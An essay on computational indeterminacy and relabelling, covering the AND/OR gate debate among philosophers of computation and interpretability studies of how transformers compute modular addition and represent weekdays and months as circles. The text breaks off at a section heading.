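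However, enriching the description of the week isn't enough by itself. Suppose we add the property U, "the shop is closed". A correspondence f preserves it only if the network has a matching property W:

W(x) ↔ U(f(x)).

In the bakery's network, W could be "keeps the van at home", which is true only of s6, so only one assignment preserves U. In the bare ring, every state plays the same part in the processing. Any W that the processing responds to is therefore true of all the states or none, and none of the seven assignments preserves U. A fact about Sundays can't single out an assignment unless one of the network's states plays a different part in the processing.

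Quine's argument still applies after any amount of enrichment, because we can reinterpret "closed" and "keeps the van at home" along with everything else. But like Putnam's argument, it casts as much doubt on the order of the week as on the names of the days.

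## The dispute over AND gates and OR gates

If we shift which day of the week each of a network's states stands for, the network still adds three days when asked to. Philosophers of computation have argued for decades, however, about a simpler device for which changing the labels seems to change what it does.

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a logic gate, an electronic component that turns two input voltages into one output voltage. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To treat the gate as performing a logical operation, we have to decide which voltage stands for true (T) and which for false (F).

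| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is true | If low is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low, high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high, low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high, high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If high counts as true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes conjunction (AND). If low counts as true instead, the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes disjunction (OR). The engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example in about 1950. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use the title phrase for cases where a physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it is actually computing.

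### Twelve functions out of sixteen

A gate with two inputs can receive four different pairs of truth values and give either output for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Exchanging true and false everywhere turns a function f into

f*(x, y) = not f(not x, not y),

because we have to translate the inputs as well as the output. Logicians call f* the dual of f.

A function is its own dual only if reversing both inputs always reverses the output. Its outputs for (T, T) and (F, F) must therefore differ, and so must its outputs for (T, F) and (F, T). Each pair can differ in two ways, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such functions. Two of them copy one of the inputs, and two reverse one. The other twelve change, as Fresco and Miłkowski point out in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*. These include every function that depends on both inputs, such as AND, OR, XOR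 ("exactly one input is true") and its dual XNOR ("both or neither are true").

Some functions of three inputs depend on all of them and are still unchanged by the swap. "At least two inputs are true" is one, because reversing all three inputs reverses the output. But functions that the swap leaves unchanged become rarer as we add inputs, falling from one in four with two inputs to one in 16 with three and one in 65,536 with five. Fresco and colleagues use this result against the suggestion that indeterminacy affects only small systems. Their count gives every function equal weight, although neither engineering nor evolution would produce every function equally often, but it shows that size alone won't remove the problem.

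### Why the swap isn't an automorphism

An automorphism of AND would preserve every fact about which inputs give which output. The swap doesn't. It turns "false AND true gives false" into "true AND false gives true", which is wrong. It takes AND to a different function, as one of De Morgan's laws describes:

not (x AND y) = (not x) OR (not y).

The gate has no symmetry apart from the one that changes nothing, because three of the four input pairs produce a low output and only one produces a high output. We can therefore work out that high stands for true if we know that the gate computes AND, or that low does if we know that it computes OR. But we don't know which of these operations its behaviour corresponds to. The gate's indeterminacy isn't symmetry-level, because in the case of the week we know the operation and lack only the labels.

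A NOT gate is a closer parallel to the week, because it is in effect a ring with two states. It turns low voltage into high and high into low, so it computes negation whichever voltage stands for true, but we can't tell from the gate which voltage that is. Fresco and colleagues don't count it as indeterminate, because both labellings give the same function. By that standard, the seven shifts don't make the weekday network's computation indeterminate either.

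*Computational Individuation* argues that exchanging the digits 0 and 1 is an automorphism, so a structuralist, who identifies digits purely by their structure, must conclude that there is only one digit, which is absurd. But the paper's proof shows that the exchange turns AND into OR and OR into AND, so it is a symmetry only if we ignore which operation is which. In a single AND gate, the two voltages play different roles, so a structuralist can tell them apart. The two states of a NOT gate do play the same role, but they can still be distinct, as Doherty and Dewhurst argue about i and −i.

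Suppose we can explain how a machine works without settling whether one of its gates computes AND or OR. Then it would be odd to call an explanation of the weekday network incomplete because it doesn't say which state stands for Monday, when it does say what the network computes. Someone might instead reject indeterminacy about gates because AND and OR are different functions that explain different things. But that reason doesn't apply to the weekday network, since every shift of the days leaves "three days later" unchanged. They would need another argument to show that the explanation is incomplete, perhaps one about mistakes like the bakery's wasted trip.

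### Grouping three voltages

We can also get two functions from one gate without exchanging true and false. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate with low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose high always counts as true and low as false. If we also count medium as false, the output is true only when both inputs are, and the gate computes AND. If we count medium as true, it computes OR.

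A second gate gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. When medium counts as false, this gate computes XOR. Under this reading, the two gates together add two binary digits. AND gives the first digit of the answer and XOR gives the second, so 1 + 1 = 10. When medium counts as true, both gates compute OR, and the device no longer adds.

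In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish the question of how to group physical states from that of how to interpret the groups. The second question arises for numbers as well as truth values. A device that adds can be interpreted as multiplying if we take each number x to represent 2ˣ, so that 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules rely on this, since the user adds lengths and reads off a product.

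### Does content have to decide?

Mark Sprevak argued in 2010 that we can't say whether a gate computes AND or OR unless its voltages represent something, even if they represent only 0 and 1. Shagrir offers a more general argument:

1. A physical system can implement several functions at the same time.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these functions in one setting and a different one in another.
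3. Something must therefore determine which function counts.
4. What determines it is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.

He supports the second step with two machines that people use for addition. One of them could also serve as a pair of OR gates, and the other couldn't. We would still say that both perform the same computation when they add. If someone later uses the first machine for something that depends on the OR gates, we would describe it differently. Its voltages are the same in both uses, so they can't explain the difference.

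In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) accepts that nothing in a gate settles whether it computes AND or OR, but he thinks we can identify the computation by its physical structure and treat the logical label as optional. For example, one gate might output 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts, while another outputs 5 volts if at least one input is. In isolation, either could serve as an AND gate. But if we put them in the same system and give each one input of 0 volts and one of 5 volts, the first outputs 0 volts and the second outputs 5, so we can tell them apart without knowing which voltage stands for true.

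Because no two gates are physically identical, Dewhurst concedes that his view might imply that no two systems perform the same computation. Fresco and Miłkowski think he concedes too much. They count two devices as computationally equivalent if they have the same number of distinct digits, the same number of processing units and the same relations between inputs and outputs. A gate with a low range of 0.11 to 0.5 volts can then be equivalent to one with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 volts, and a hydraulic gate can be equivalent to an electrical one. Their criterion still leaves open whether these gates compute AND or OR.

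Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposed something similar. According to Shagrir, Coelho Mollo identifies a device's computation with a table of input and output classes, whatever physical states make up those classes, and regards the logical function as an addition to that computation. This fits the view that invariants are enough, because the table contains what remains when we remove the names "true" and "false".

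Shagrir objects that a gate with three distinguishable voltages could then never perform the same computation as a gate with two. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all do their job by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few of them also respond to an intermediate voltage. It seems reasonable to still say that they all compute AND. He adds that scientists often explain a system's ability by citing such a function, without asking whether the system also has a more detailed structure. For instance, the vision scientist David Marr explained edge detection by describing the mathematical function that the system computes.

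This is a good objection to making the most detailed table the only computational description, but it doesn't show that we have to use content to choose a description. We can group voltages together because their differences don't matter for what we want to explain. Curtis-Trudel similarly argues that a system has a unique computational identity only relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and that this is enough for computational explanation.

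### Looking outside the gate

Others think that something outside the gate determines what it computes, but that this something needn't be content. Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to the devices immediately around a computing system, such as a keyboard and display, or an animal's sense receptors and muscles. If the three-voltage gate makes an arm move only when its output is high, we have a reason to group medium with low and say that the gate computes AND.

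Shagrir replies that movements need grouping too. Suppose a medium output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. If only large movements count, the gate computes AND, but if any movement counts, it computes OR. He also thinks we could replace the machinery between the gate and the arm without changing what the gate computes, as long as every output still produced the same movement. Shagrir and Jens Harbecke argued this at length in 2019. They hold that a system's relation to its environment determines what it computes, through the content of its states.

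Researchers have investigated such a question in a locust neuron that fires as an object approaches on a collision course. Its peak firing helps trigger the insect's escape. Fresco and colleagues describe how Fabrizio Gabbiani's group tested whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, which depend on how large the object looks and how fast its image is growing. Sums didn't fit the recorded firing rates. The group found evidence that, roughly speaking, the neuron's input branches take logarithms, the signals add where the branches meet, and the output region reverses the logarithm. Since log a + log b = log(a × b), the neuron as a whole multiplies the signals.

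The junction in the middle still adds under one labelling and multiplies under another. But the parts before and after it use the multiplication, so an explanation of the escape should mention multiplication. Fresco and colleagues admit that one could ask the same question about the surrounding parts. They think we may sometimes be able to say only that the junction computes one function relative to its surroundings computing another.

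*Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the opposite view, that neither a device's environment nor the larger system it belongs to affects what it computes. On that view, the locust's input and output regions help us describe the junction's role but can't change what it computes.

We could also ask what the arm is for. Shagrir notes that some philosophers now appeal to facts about the environment without appealing to content. They can say that the relevant function is the one that helps the device do what evolution selected it for, or what its designer intended. If the arm exists to pick apples and only its large movements reach them, we should group medium with low. If it exists to scare birds away and any movement does so, we should group medium with high.

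Shagrir doubts this will always work, since a medium movement might reach small apples. That would be a problem if picking small apples were also part of the arm's function. If it were only a side effect, the function would still support interpreting the gate as AND. So the proposal needs a way to distinguish functions from side effects, but theories of function need one anyway.

Shagrir also imagines a case in which content and function support different descriptions of the gate. A low output represents an apple, while medium and high outputs both represent an orange, but only a high output moves the arm. We should say that the gate computes OR if we want to explain how the device sorts fruit, and AND if we want to explain when the arm moves. He thinks we should choose the description that fits the content whenever we want to explain the sorting. I think the example gives us two things to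 explain and a suitable description for each. It also assumes that the outputs already represent fruit, and someone who thinks content depends on function will want to know why a medium output represents an orange.

### Shagrir's challenge to Egan

Shagrir used a two-voltage version of the arm to challenge Egan, who regards content as a gloss but thinks that what a system computes is real. His gate, S, gives a low output only when both inputs are low. Its inputs come from a left and a right sensor on the arm's grasping surface. In one device, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

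| Sensors under pressure | First device: inputs → output | Arm | Second device: inputs → output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| One | one high, one low → high | moves | one low, one high → high | still |
| Both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

The first arm moves if either sensor detects pressure, and the second moves only if both do. Shagrir says we would explain the first arm's movement by saying that S computes OR, and the second's by saying that S computes AND. But S is the same gate in both devices, so the difference must come from something outside it. According to Shagrir, it comes from what the voltages represent, since high voltage represents pressure in the first device and low voltage represents it in the second.

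This creates a dilemma for Egan. If her theory specifies only what S does with voltages, it can't distinguish the OR explanation from the AND explanation. Mathematical content would then be no more a part of the theory than the content "pressure" is. But if her theory specifies which function S computes, it has to explain what determines this. Egan dismissed strange interpretations of computing systems because they explain nothing, but here each interpretation explains one of the devices.

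In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the facts outside S are causal, not semantic. The sensors determine which voltages S receives, and S's own causal organisation determines how it responds to them. Once we specify how S behaves with different input voltages, she says, its computational description is fully determinate. We may add that a voltage represents pressure, but that doesn't explain why the arm moves.

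Egan seems right about the movement, since we can follow the signal from the pressure to the voltage, through S and on to the arm, and predict every row of the table without mentioning representation. Her reply is less convincing when it suggests that S is an OR gate under certain input voltages and an AND gate under others. Both devices send S high and low voltages, and S responds to the same inputs in the same way in each. The devices differ in how pressure affects the inputs and in which output moves the arm, so the whole device, not S alone, behaves like an OR gate or an AND gate.

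### More content or more mechanism?

Shagrir also argues that the indeterminacy can extend to the entire system. In the first device, the arm moves if at least one sensor detects pressure, which means it stays still only if both sensors are free. If "true" stands for pressure and movement, the device computes OR, but if "true" stands for no pressure and no movement, the device computes AND. We have described all the wiring and still don't know which is correct.

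But the arm's behavior is the same under both descriptions. The wiring determines whether one touch is enough to move the arm, and we can state this in terms of pressure and movement, without using "true" and "false". Connecting the gate to the world therefore gives us a wider mechanism, and we don't also need content to explain the arm's movement, which is what we wanted to explain.

Errors are harder to describe in this way. Suppose the left sensor in the first device jams and always produces a high voltage. The arm then moves even when nothing is touching it, and the wiring explains why. To call this a fault, we also need to know that the arm was supposed to respond to touch. Shagrir can say that the high voltage misrepresents the pressure, while someone who relies on the designer's purpose can say that the device isn't doing what it was designed to do.

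These answers may not be far apart. Shagrir allows that content might be analysable in terms of functions, but says his view would still stand because content would still determine the computation. His opponents would say that the functions determine it. Both sides would then agree about which facts explain the fault but disagree about whether those facts amount to representation.

The same goes for the bakery's network, where the wiring explains what the van does and the purpose of the deliveries explains which trips are mistakes. But we need the wiring to explain less about the network than about the gate. Without the wiring, we can't say whether S contributes an OR or an AND to the arm's behaviour, whereas the network's middle layers add the same number of days whichever state we match with Monday.

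## Networks trained on modular arithmetic

The seven-state network is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real networks on modular addition and worked out how they compute it. We can relabel the domain of one of these explanations by an automorphism and check which parts change.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, and it gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Every number is a separate token with no digits inside it, so at the start of training nothing connects the token for 14 with the token for 13. The experimenters trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it needed around 10,000 passes through the data before it could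 answer the pairs it had never seen. (Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".)

### How the network adds

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed at 113 equally spaced positions round a circle, with 0 at the top and each number k positions on from the one before. We call k the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go round in their usual order. If k is 14, the number 1 is at position 14, 2 is at position 28, and 8 is at position 112, right beside 0. The number x lies at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wx) and sin(wx). Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same arrangement, so there are only 56 different frequencies. The network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

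It adds a and b in four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb at the five frequencies.
2. The attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb). This amounts to turning through a's angle and then through b's.
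3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). This is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it isn't.
4. The network adds up the five cosines for each candidate and chooses the one with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 8 steps of 14 positions go almost exactly once round the circle. The other four frequencies give the same wrong answer −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer, the only one where all the waves peak together, gets 5.

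A network can contain sines and cosines without relying on them, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation and measured the effect on the loss, a measure of error. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting other frequencies did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The neurons pass their results to the output along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

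The explanation is approximate in places. In 79 of the 512 neurons, no single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activity. The sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the output scores. But when the experimenters replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of what the explanation leaves out seems to be noise.

### Renaming the numbers

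Renaming every number x as ux modulo 113 keeps the addition table correct for any number u from 1 to 112. As with addition modulo 7, this works because multiplying by a nonzero number preserves every sum.

Renaming the numbers changes the frequencies. If x is renamed y = ux, the wave cos(2πkx/113) becomes cos(2πku⁻¹y/113), where u⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by u modulo 113. Frequency k therefore becomes ku⁻¹, so taking u = 14 turns frequency 14 into frequency 1. Renaming in the other direction, from ux to x, turns frequency k into ku.

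| | Original names | After renaming x as 14x |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 1, 54, 11, 3, 36 |
| Number of frequencies | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth frequency divided by the first | 3 | 3 |
| Total for the wrong answer above | 1.4 (8 too high) | 1.4 (1 too low) |
| Loss without the ten directions | 5.27 | 5.27 |

The claim "It uses frequency 14" therefore depends on the labels, and a suitable u could replace 14 with any of the other 55 frequencies. The algorithm and the number of frequencies stay the same. So do the results of the interventions, because deleting frequency 1 under the new labels is the same operation on the same weights as deleting frequency 14 under the old ones.

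The choice of frequencies is more than a choice of labels, because a renaming applies to all five at once and preserves the ratios between them. Under any renaming, one of this network's frequencies is still three times another, as 42 is three times 14. There are 3,819,816 ways to pick five frequencies out of 56. Renaming connects each set with 55 others (u and −u have the same effect), which leaves 68,211 classes of sets, and no renaming turns a set in one class into a set in another. Which class a network uses can matter, because the ratios determine how close the score of the best wrong answer comes to that of the right one.

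So far the inputs and outputs have shared their names. But Nanda and colleagues gave the network separate weights for reading a number in and for scoring it as an answer, and only the training examples connect the two. Suppose we rename the inputs by a function α and the outputs by a function γ, and require only that the table stay correct:

α(a) + α(b) = γ(a + b).

Setting b = 0 gives γ(a) = α(a) + α(0), so α(a) + α(b) = α(a + b) + α(0). The function α(x) − α(0) therefore preserves addition, which means it must be multiplication by some u. Writing s for α(0), we get α(x) = ux + s and γ(c) = uc + 2s. There are 112 choices of u and 113 of s, which gives 112 × 113 = 12,656 labellings. If u is 1 and s is 10, for instance, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 13 + 14 = 27. The name 0 can now go to any input, so the input 0 is no longer special.

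The shift s rotates the circles without changing the frequencies, so it changes each wave's phase, the angle at which it starts. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simpler networks that add modulo 23. They found that each neuron's input weights follow a wave cos(wx + φ), its output weights follow a wave cos(wc + ψ), and after training ψ is twice φ. The doubling makes sense because both inputs contribute the offset φ. Shifting the labels lowers φ by ws and ψ by 2ws, so the individual phases change but ψ is still twice φ.

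He et al. also explain how each neuron ends up with its frequency. The random starting weights contain some of every frequency, and one comes to dominate during training. It is typically one that starts out large, with phases already close to the doubling rule. When the modulus is prime, the task favours no frequency, so the random start determines which one dominates.

Frequencies aren't all interchangeable when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. No automorphism turns it into a wave that gives all 66 numbers different positions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained modulo 66 tend to learn repeating waves of this sort, and this tendency doesn't depend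 on how the numbers are labelled.

### Clock and Pizza

If relabelling removed every difference between networks, what remained would explain very little. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide a test in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where they report what look like two different mechanisms for the same task. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that one, with ordinary attention, used the Clock, their name for the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found. The other, with attention fixed at constant values, used an algorithm they call the Pizza.

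The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and both pairs have a midpoint in the direction of 3. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. So if two numbers add up to 6, their midpoint is on the line through 3 and 9, and the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross.

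The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If we rename every x as ux and change the frequency to match, w(a − b) and w(a + b − c) keep their values. Shifting the inputs by s and the outputs by 2s also leaves both unchanged, so no renaming can turn one formula into the other.

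Renaming also leaves Zhong and colleagues' measurements unchanged. They grouped the input pairs by the difference a − b and compared how much the right answer's score varied within groups with how much it varied overall. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Renaming turns each difference d into ud, which relabels the groups but keeps the same pairs together, so neither ratio changes. They also measured how similarly small changes to the two inputs' embeddings affected the scores. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

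The constant-attention network partly makes up for the weakness of the Pizza algorithm by using several circles. It answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. Each main circle also has a companion with double the frequency, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle are neighbours. The companions contribute little after training. The doubling is also the same under every renaming, because it is a ratio between frequencies.

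Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the Clock and Pizza networks are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they studied hundreds of networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, the signals entering the neurons of one frequency formed a filled disc, which is what midpoints would produce. They conclude that the pure Clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally. That may be right about this stage of the processing, but their comparison of the embeddings' effects still found a strong overall difference between the two designs, although it couldn't classify every network correctly.

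McCracken and colleagues had already argued that the Clock, the Pizza and some simpler networks all follow one method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number in every set. The number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

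To compare neurons, McCracken and colleagues rename the inputs so that every neuron has frequency 1. For a prime modulus, this is the renaming by automorphisms described above, and it removes differences that come from the labels. They choose a new renaming for each frequency, because no single renaming turns both 14 and 42 into 1. But the network adds up cosines of different frequencies for each answer, which works only if all the cosines use the same labels for the answers. The technique therefore suits the study of one group of neurons at a time, while an explanation of the whole network has to keep the ratios between the frequencies.

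Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two mechanisms or two versions of one depends on how much detail we think a mechanism includes, not on the labels.

### Multiplication as a change of domain

Renaming numbers in a way that isn't an automorphism can hide a mechanism. Earlier researchers found a little of every frequency in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, which made multiplication seem to need a messier algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that these researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order.

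Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. We multiply powers by adding their exponents, so multiplication modulo 113 becomes addition modulo 112. For example, 81 is 3⁴, and 17 is 3⁵ because 3⁵ = 243 = 2 × 113 + 17. Their product is therefore 3⁹, which is 21 modulo 113.

Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and arranged the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Four frequencies then stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were in their usual order. The network was adding exponents by the same trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had found for addition. Nguyen saw the same pattern for ten different primes, and in about 80% of runs with different random starts.

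The discrete logarithm is an isomorphism between the numbers 1 to 112 under multiplication and the numbers 0 to 111 under addition, not an automorphism of either. Someone who assumed that the network's states mirrored the usual order of the numbers would be wrong about the target domain, and the experiments are evidence against that assumption. No experiment favours one automorphism over another in this way, because an automorphism only exchanges the frequencies and leaves the same number of strong ones.

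The new domain has its own symmetries, because any of 47 other numbers could replace 3 as the base. Changing the base can turn frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 into 50, 24, 1 and 56. Frequency 56 stays the same for every base. Its wave takes one value for even exponents and another for odd exponents, so it separates squares modulo 113 from non-squares. The claim that the network uses frequency 56 is therefore true for any base, unlike the claim that it uses frequency 47.

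### Other groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the algorithm for addition is a special case of one that works for every finite group. Their main example is the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

The proposal relies on group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition, the matrix for x is a rotation through the angle wx, and each frequency w gives a different representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest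 for the right answer.

The network they studied most closely used two representations. The "sign" representation assigns each rearrangement 1 or −1, and the "standard" representation assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. When they removed the standard representation of the combined element from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Removing the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009.

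Relabelling has less effect here than in modular addition. All 120 automorphisms of this group come from renumbering the five objects, and renumbering leaves the diagonal total of every matrix unchanged. So the standard representation remains the standard representation under all of them, whereas frequency 14 can become any other frequency. (With six objects, half of the 1,440 automorphisms exchange the standard representation for another of the same size.)

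Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned different sets of representations for the group of rearrangements of five objects in 50 runs with different random starts. They concluded that the networks share a family of mechanisms, but that studying one network doesn't show which members of the family another will use. Relabelling the group's elements can't remove these differences. With addition modulo a prime, relabelling would remove some differences between runs, because two networks that each used a single frequency would differ only in their labels.

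Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and found a different algorithm, in which networks break the problem down using subgroups. One subgroup consists of the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object in place. The other 96 fall into four sets of 24, called cosets, according to where they move that object. If we renumber the objects, a mechanism based on the first object might become one based on the third, but it still tracks where a single object goes. As with the Clock and the Pizza, relabelling can't settle which account is right. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) extends the set-up to other tasks, such as computing aba⁻¹. The group's automorphisms preserve these tasks too, because the tasks are built from the same operation.

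### What could the explanation be missing?

Modular addition is close to an ideal example for defenders of invariants. The algorithm, the ratios between frequencies, the doubling of phases and the difference between the Clock and Pizza formulas all stay the same under relabelling. An explanation limited to these invariants would lose only facts such as which activation pattern stands for 5, and none of the steps depends on those facts.

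A critic who thinks that content is missing needs a failure that depends on which number a state stands for, as the bakery's wasted trip depended on the day. Suppose we label every output ten too high, so that the network answers "25" to 7 + 8 and all its other answers are wrong too. If we also label each input five higher, the same question becomes 12 + 13, and "25" is correct. The failure was a mismatch between the two sets of labels, which we can describe without saying what any state stands for. The critic would have a better case if the output controlled a machine that had to dispense 25 coins, because renaming the numbers doesn't change how many coins come out, but Nanda and colleagues' network has no such task.

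On the view that inputs and outputs supply content, the tokens can serve as anchors. If inputs and outputs share their names, connecting one token other than 0 to its number rules out every automorphism except the identity. If they don't, we need to connect two input tokens to their numbers. But in this network, only the additions a token appears in connect it to a number, and those are the same under every labelling.

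The interface also seems to matter little to how the network adds. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model (a type of network used to generate images) that adds numbers presented as pictures. The model turns the pictures into periodic features and combines them with the same trigonometric identities. A richer interface might settle what the states stand for, but we would still explain the addition in the same way.

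Those who think the content was never determinate can point out that addition modulo 113 does not distinguish 1 from 5, just as complex arithmetic does not distinguish i from −i. Training would have gone exactly the same way if the experimenters had intended any of the other 111 labellings. This holds even if, as someone who follows Dennett might object, they gave the network a definite function by using a particular token to mean the number 5.

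## Circles for weekdays and months in language models

Ordinary text lacks the built-in symmetry of a modular addition table, so a language model's states for the days may not have the symmetry that the weekday puzzle depends on. Researchers have found circles of days and months in several language models and measured them closely enough to check for this symmetry.

### Finding the circles

Many interpretability researchers have looked for concepts, such as whether a statement is true, that correspond to a single direction in activation space, but a circle takes up two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for multidimensional features like this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation pattern by adding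 up only a few of them. For Mistral 7B, an open language model, each dictionary had 65,536 directions.

Two entries could describe a circle, but nearly every point would then require both, which the autoencoder's training penalises. So the autoencoder tends to learn many entries that point in slightly different directions round the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activation patterns from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

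In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, researchers sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly half of the groups. The seven days formed a circle in calendar order in one group, as did the twelve months in another and the years of the twentieth century in a third. In Mistral 7B, the researchers looked through about 2,000 groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else as clear.

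Weekdays and months form circular features, which are sets of activation patterns that lie around a circle in a plane of activation space, in the order of a cyclic concept. The autoencoders were not given the order of the days, so the order is a discovery. The experimenters supplied the names by colouring each point according to the token that produced it.

Mistral's circles also have extra points that reduce their symmetry. Tokens for "weekend" produce patterns between those for Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" produce patterns between those for December and January, with the other seasons elsewhere among the months. The "weekend" point lies in only one of the seven gaps between days, so a relabelling that preserves the distances must keep that gap where it is. Of the 14 symmetries of the week without this point, only the identity and the reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday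 remain. If the four seasons lie exactly three months apart, 8 of the 24 symmetries of the months remain.

### Changing the day inside a model

A network can contain a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?", covering every starting day and every interval from one to seven days. They asked similar questions about months.

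| Model | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as someone who guesses, although it has both circles.

For the other two models, the experimenters fitted a probe that turns the activation pattern on the day's token into a point on a circle, with Monday at angle zero and each later day a seventh of a turn further on. To replace Monday with Friday, they moved the pattern to Friday's point in the circle's plane and set the rest to its average over all the questions. They compared the model's scores for the old and new answers. In the early layers, the edit had almost as much effect as replacing the layer's whole pattern on that token with the one from a question about the new day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded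 that the angle encodes the day.

The experimenters had fitted the probe to these questions, so it might have picked out a plane that works only for those questions. To check, they intervened on the plane that the autoencoder had found in Mistral's eighth layer. This changed the difference between the two scores to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe. When they reused both in the sixth layer, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe lost its effect, giving 0.03.

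As in the relabelling argument, the choice of labels makes no difference here. If the experimenters had put Tuesday at angle zero and moved every other day to match, they would have inserted exactly the same activations. The interventions are good evidence that the model gets the day from the angle, but they connect angles to days only through the tokens at the input and output. (How the model then does the sum is a separate question.)

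### Why text produces a circle

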